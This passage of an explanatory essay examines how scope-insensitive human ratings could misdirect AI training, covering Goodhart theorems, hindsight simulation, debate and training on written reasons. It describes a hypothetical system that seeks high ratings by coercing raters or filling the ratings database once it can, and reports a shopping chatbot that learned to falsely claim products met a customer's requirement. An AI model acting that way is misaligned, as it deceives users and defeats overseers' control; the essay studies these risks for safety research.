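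Tyre then imagines giving an AI a trillion examples of happy situations, such as picnics and reading on a rainy day, along with near misses such as a camping trip that someone hated. So many examples might capture everything important about happiness, even if some borderline cases stayed unclear. He wouldn't mind if the system decided that happy people could live as computer emulations, but the examples would have to rule out creating beings that acted happy but felt nothing, which would horrify him.

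This reply is much weaker for scope. A trillion descriptions of happy individuals don't show how much better it is to have two million happy people than one million. Adding examples with large numbers would help only if people scored them accurately. Otherwise, the system would learn people's insensitivity more precisely. In an extreme example, a commenter on the dialogue believes most people would say that society should pay an infinite amount to save one child from leukaemia. A system that took this answer literally could not value saving a million children more than saving one.

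### Whether training produces a system that seeks high ratings

Wentworth expects an AI to learn a roughly human concept of happiness even without labelled examples, but he worries that the concept may not guide the AI's actions. Whenever happiness and high ratings diverge during training, a system earns more reward by pursuing the ratings. After its release, a system that had learned to pursue high ratings might force raters to press the approval button or fill the ratings database with approvals.

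Tyre objects that training would heavily penalise such plans. He also thinks a system would learn simple rules, such as not hurting people, before it could understand the rating process in detail. Wentworth answers that a system that understood its training might spare simulated raters only because real raters would otherwise mark it down, and that it would lose this reason once it could control the real raters. By the end, Tyre tentatively accepts the logic but remains cautious about applying it to real systems. GPT-4, the leading model at the time, seemed to him more like a collection of overlapping rules of thumb than a planner with a single goal.

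Yudkowsky denies that training on an exact measure reliably produces a system that pursues that measure. Item 20 is therefore a claim about what would happen if a system did maximise ratings, as Wentworth points out. Rohin Shah, head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told Robert Wiblin in a 2026 interview that there is no particularly compelling argument that AI systems will end up with catastrophically different goals by default. He still finds this plausible enough to justify a significant effort to prevent it.

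These replies weaken the argument for expecting extinction more than the argument for expecting misdirected effort. A system that copied raters' habits without aiming for high ratings would still treat a thousand deaths and a million deaths as nearly the same.

### When selecting on a flawed score still works

Another commenter on the dialogue disputed Wentworth's claim that an approximation has to hold everywhere, citing theorems about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable when people optimise for it. Thomas (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, presents the model behind them:

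score = true value + error

Suppose the error in a plan's score is independent of the plan's true value, and a developer selects plans with higher and higher scores. If extreme errors are very rare, as on a bell curve, the true value of the selected plans keeps rising. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge ones are far more common than on a bell curve, and true values are not heavy-tailed, the highest scores come almost entirely from huge errors. The selected plans are then no better on average than plans chosen at random.

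When both parts follow bell curves with an average of zero, the expected true value is:

expected true value = score × σ<sub>V</sub>² ÷ (σ<sub>V</sub>² + σ<sub>X</sub>²)

Here σ<sub>V</sub> and σ<sub>X</sub> are the standard deviations of the true value and the error. If σ<sub>X</sub> is twice σ<sub>V</sub>, the fraction is one-fifth. A plan with a score of 10 is then worth 2 on average, and a plan with a score of 100 is worth 20. Each score is five times the plan's expected value, but a higher score still indicates a better plan.

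Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) applied this reasoning to language models in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. Developers often penalise a model during training for moving too far from its original behaviour. Relaxing this penalty allows the true value to rise without limit if errors are light-tailed, but if they are heavy-tailed, a model can earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original. The researchers found that the reward models they tested seemed to have light-tailed errors, but warned that future sources of reward may not.

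The original theorem's biggest weakness is its assumption of independence. Scope-insensitive ratings violate it, because the more people a plan saves, the further its score falls below its true value.

### What scope insensitivity adds

The theorem still applies to the logarithm of the number of lives saved. Suppose, as before, that raters add one point for each tenfold increase in lives saved, and further points for an appealing description. If the two parts are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, then on average half of a plan's lead over the average score will come from its description. A plan that scores six points above average will then typically save about 1,000 times as many people as an average plan. If all six points came from lives saved, it would save a million times as many. Selecting plans with higher scores therefore still saves more people, but far fewer than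 raters would expect if they took the scores at face value.

Flattened scores could be more dangerous when a plan may cause deaths. Suppose a plan loses one point for each tenfold increase in deaths. A plan that is certain to kill 1,000 people loses 3 points, while one with a 30 per cent chance of killing a billion loses only 2.7 on average. A system that averages the scores of possible outcomes would choose the second plan, although it kills 300 million people on average. The system could make this choice without deceiving anyone or seizing control of the ratings.

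When the choice is between ways of saving lives, the same flattening makes a system too cautious. In the earlier example, it would save 1,000 people for certain rather than take an even chance of saving a million. This caution prevents reckless gambles, but it would also rule out almost any work on unlikely disasters.

### Results that arrive too late

With a long-horizon goal, raters also have to predict what a plan will do. Yudkowsky argues in item 29 of his list that people can't tell by inspecting an AI's output whether its consequences will be good, because the output takes effect in a world they only partly understand.

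Waiting for the result may not help much even when there is time. Suppose a severe pandemic has a 1 per cent chance of starting each year, and a plan would halve this chance if it worked. The chance of fifty years without a pandemic is about 61 per cent if the plan fails and 78 per cent if it works. After fifty years without one, someone who initially gave the plan an even chance of working would be only 56 per cent confident that it had worked.

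Where the outcome becomes clear sooner, a developer can wait for it or simulate it before asking for a rating. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested simulation in *RLHS*, using chatbots that advised customers about shopping, restaurants and courses. In the shopping task, the chatbot had access to the features of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. Buying nothing was worth 0, and buying a product that failed the customer's requirement was worth −1. Buying a suitable product was worth the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

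The researchers used a larger language model to play the customer and to compare pairs of conversations, with 10,000 training comparisons per task. In the standard version, the model judged the conversations before learning how the purchase turned out. Training on these judgements raised satisfaction but lowered the true value of customers' decisions. One chatbot, for example, learned to claim falsely that two products had the 8K screen resolution a customer wanted. In the hindsight version, the model first learned whether the product met the requirement, and training raised both satisfaction and true value.

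Liang and colleagues then tested shopping chatbots trained in these two ways. The 200 participants rated the service from 1 to 5, both before and after buyers learned whether the product was suitable.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
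| Regret, measured by returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots received almost the same immediate ratings, although one led people to much worse decisions. This is good evidence that the timing of feedback matters, but people learned the outcome within minutes. That outcome was also a fact about the product, already true when the customer asked, so the experiment dealt with hidden information more than with an uncertain future. Liang and colleagues say that longer, multi-stage processes may need more adaptive simulations.

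The method has a safeguard that would be hard to keep for plans that span decades. The outcome simulator does not receive the chatbot's sales talk, so the chatbot cannot gain by exaggerating, even if the simulator is inaccurate. To simulate a fifty-year pandemic plan, however, the simulator would need the plan as input, and a system could then learn to write plans that exploit the simulator's mistakes. Hindsight also wouldn't remove scope insensitivity, because a rater who learned that a plan had saved a million people would still have to judge how much better that was than saving a thousand.

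### Comparing plans with reference outcomes

One remedy is to show raters each plan beside fixed outcomes that save, say, 100, 10,000 and a million people, and ask where the plan belongs among them. Earlier experiments give this some support. Most students ranked medical treatments by lives saved once they saw comparable figures, and two language models rated sums of money almost in proportion when all the sums were in one list. These experiments did not train an AI system on the answers, though.

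Comparisons are also better for ranking plans than for measuring how much they differ. A plan that raters place between 10,000 and a million lives could be anywhere in a hundredfold range. The developer's choice of reference outcomes may also affect the ratings, since recently seen death tolls can change people's choices. Using the same references for every plan would make the ratings consistent, but they could still be wrong.

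### Correcting for the raters' bias

If an error is as predictable as Yudkowsky believes, a developer might model it and remove it. But the developer cannot tell from ratings alone which part is the error. Someone who scores 1,000 lives at 3 and a million at 6 may value every life equally and use the scale badly, or may sincerely value each additional life less. To distinguish these explanations, the developer needs other evidence, such as what people endorse after careful thought.

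The correction must also match how the question presents the numbers. With the exponents from the experiment on war deaths, a doubled rating implies nearly nine times as many deaths if people saw deaths per war, but only twice as many if they saw deaths per day. Where answers barely change with the numbers, as in Atlanta, the correction would be useless, because a random 10 per cent change in the average offer would imply a hundredfold change in the number of birds.

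### Deliberation and debate

Careful thought might reduce the error before it reaches the data, but the evidence is mixed. Many people changed their answers about population size and extinction when prompted to reflect. However, teaching people to multiply probability by harm hardly changed their priorities, and step-by-step reasoning made language models favour a single child even more.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) describes a more structured method, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Each system has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, so the judge may reach answers they could not have found alone. In a debate about two rescue plans, one system could point out that its opponent is telling a moving story about a plan that would save only a hundredth as many people.

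That would help only a judge willing to act on the point. Irving and Askell suggest that debate may correct the biases of good judges and worsen those of poor ones. They proposed testing this with people playing the AI debaters, because the main uncertainties were about human psychology.

Later experiments used language models as debaters. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked people questions about stories they could not read. People answered 88 per cent correctly with the help of a debate and 60 per cent without one. This is encouraging for factual disputes, such as how many people a plan would reach. But those questions had known answers, and there is no answer key for a plan's effects over fifty years or for how much a million lives matter.

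In reply to Yudkowsky's item 29, one of the DeepMind researchers suggested a related idea, which is to judge an AI's reasoning when nobody can yet see the consequences. Raters could check whether a pandemic plan counts the right people and relies on sound evidence about infection. But they could approve every step and still give nearly the same score to saving a thousand people and saving a million.

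### Training on written reasons

Developers can also train a model on explanations of why it should act in certain ways, not only on ratings of its actions. The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses to train its Claude models mostly gives such reasons, though it keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. An explanation can include the principle that each additional death matters as much as the first, which a reward model could not learn from ratings that barely change as the death toll rises.

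Kutasov and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested how well such training carries over to new situations. When they trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, the models' own misbehaviour fell to about zero on one test of fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved test scores but not the results of separate audits.

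This suggests that reasons can generalise better than examples of correct behaviour. But the tests concerned misbehaviour, not sensitivity to the number of people affected. A model can also state a principle correctly without following it. GPT-5's medical decisions, for example, did not match the costs it stated. A developer who relied on written reasons would therefore still need to check the model's choices while varying the number of people affected.

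### Multiplying by the number of people

The most direct remedy is to ask people only about effects on individuals and let a computer handle the numbers:

value of a plan = chance of success × number of people × value per person

Raters might decide, for instance, how many serious injuries are as bad as one death, without ever seeing a number in the millions. Their answers could still be wrong, but if they judge an injury to be three times as bad as it is, the value of preventing injuries will be three times too high at every scale, whereas the error in a flat rating grows with the number of people. Ordinary software should multiply the raters' values by the number of people affected, because even when researchers told GPT-5 which costs to use, its decisions sometimes moved in the wrong direction.

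The formula makes exaggeration much more rewarding, because a plan that overstates the number of people tenfold gets ten times the value instead of one extra point. The estimates of success and the number of people must therefore come from a forecaster that the planning system cannot influence. Liang and colleagues kept their simulator separate from the chatbot for a similar reason.

Multiplication also takes the choice of aggregation rule away from the raters, since they never see the totals. By default, the developer who writes the formula decides whether value should rise in proportion to the number of people, whether it has a ceiling, how much future lives count and how to treat very small probabilities. The developer cannot work out the answers from judgements about one injury or one death. A developer who uses raw ratings instead also accepts a rule, and if the raters respond like the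 Atlanta shoppers, the number affected will hardly change the result.

Irving and Askell expect people to disagree about values even after ideal reflection. They suggest that a system facing such a disagreement could choose an action that is reasonable on every view, or do nothing until people have deliberated further. Waiting is a poor fallback when the goal is to prevent a pandemic, because people can die during the delay. The developer, or a public authority if the plan would affect the public, therefore has to choose a rule for handling such disagreements before the system acts, and publish the rule so that others can challenge it.
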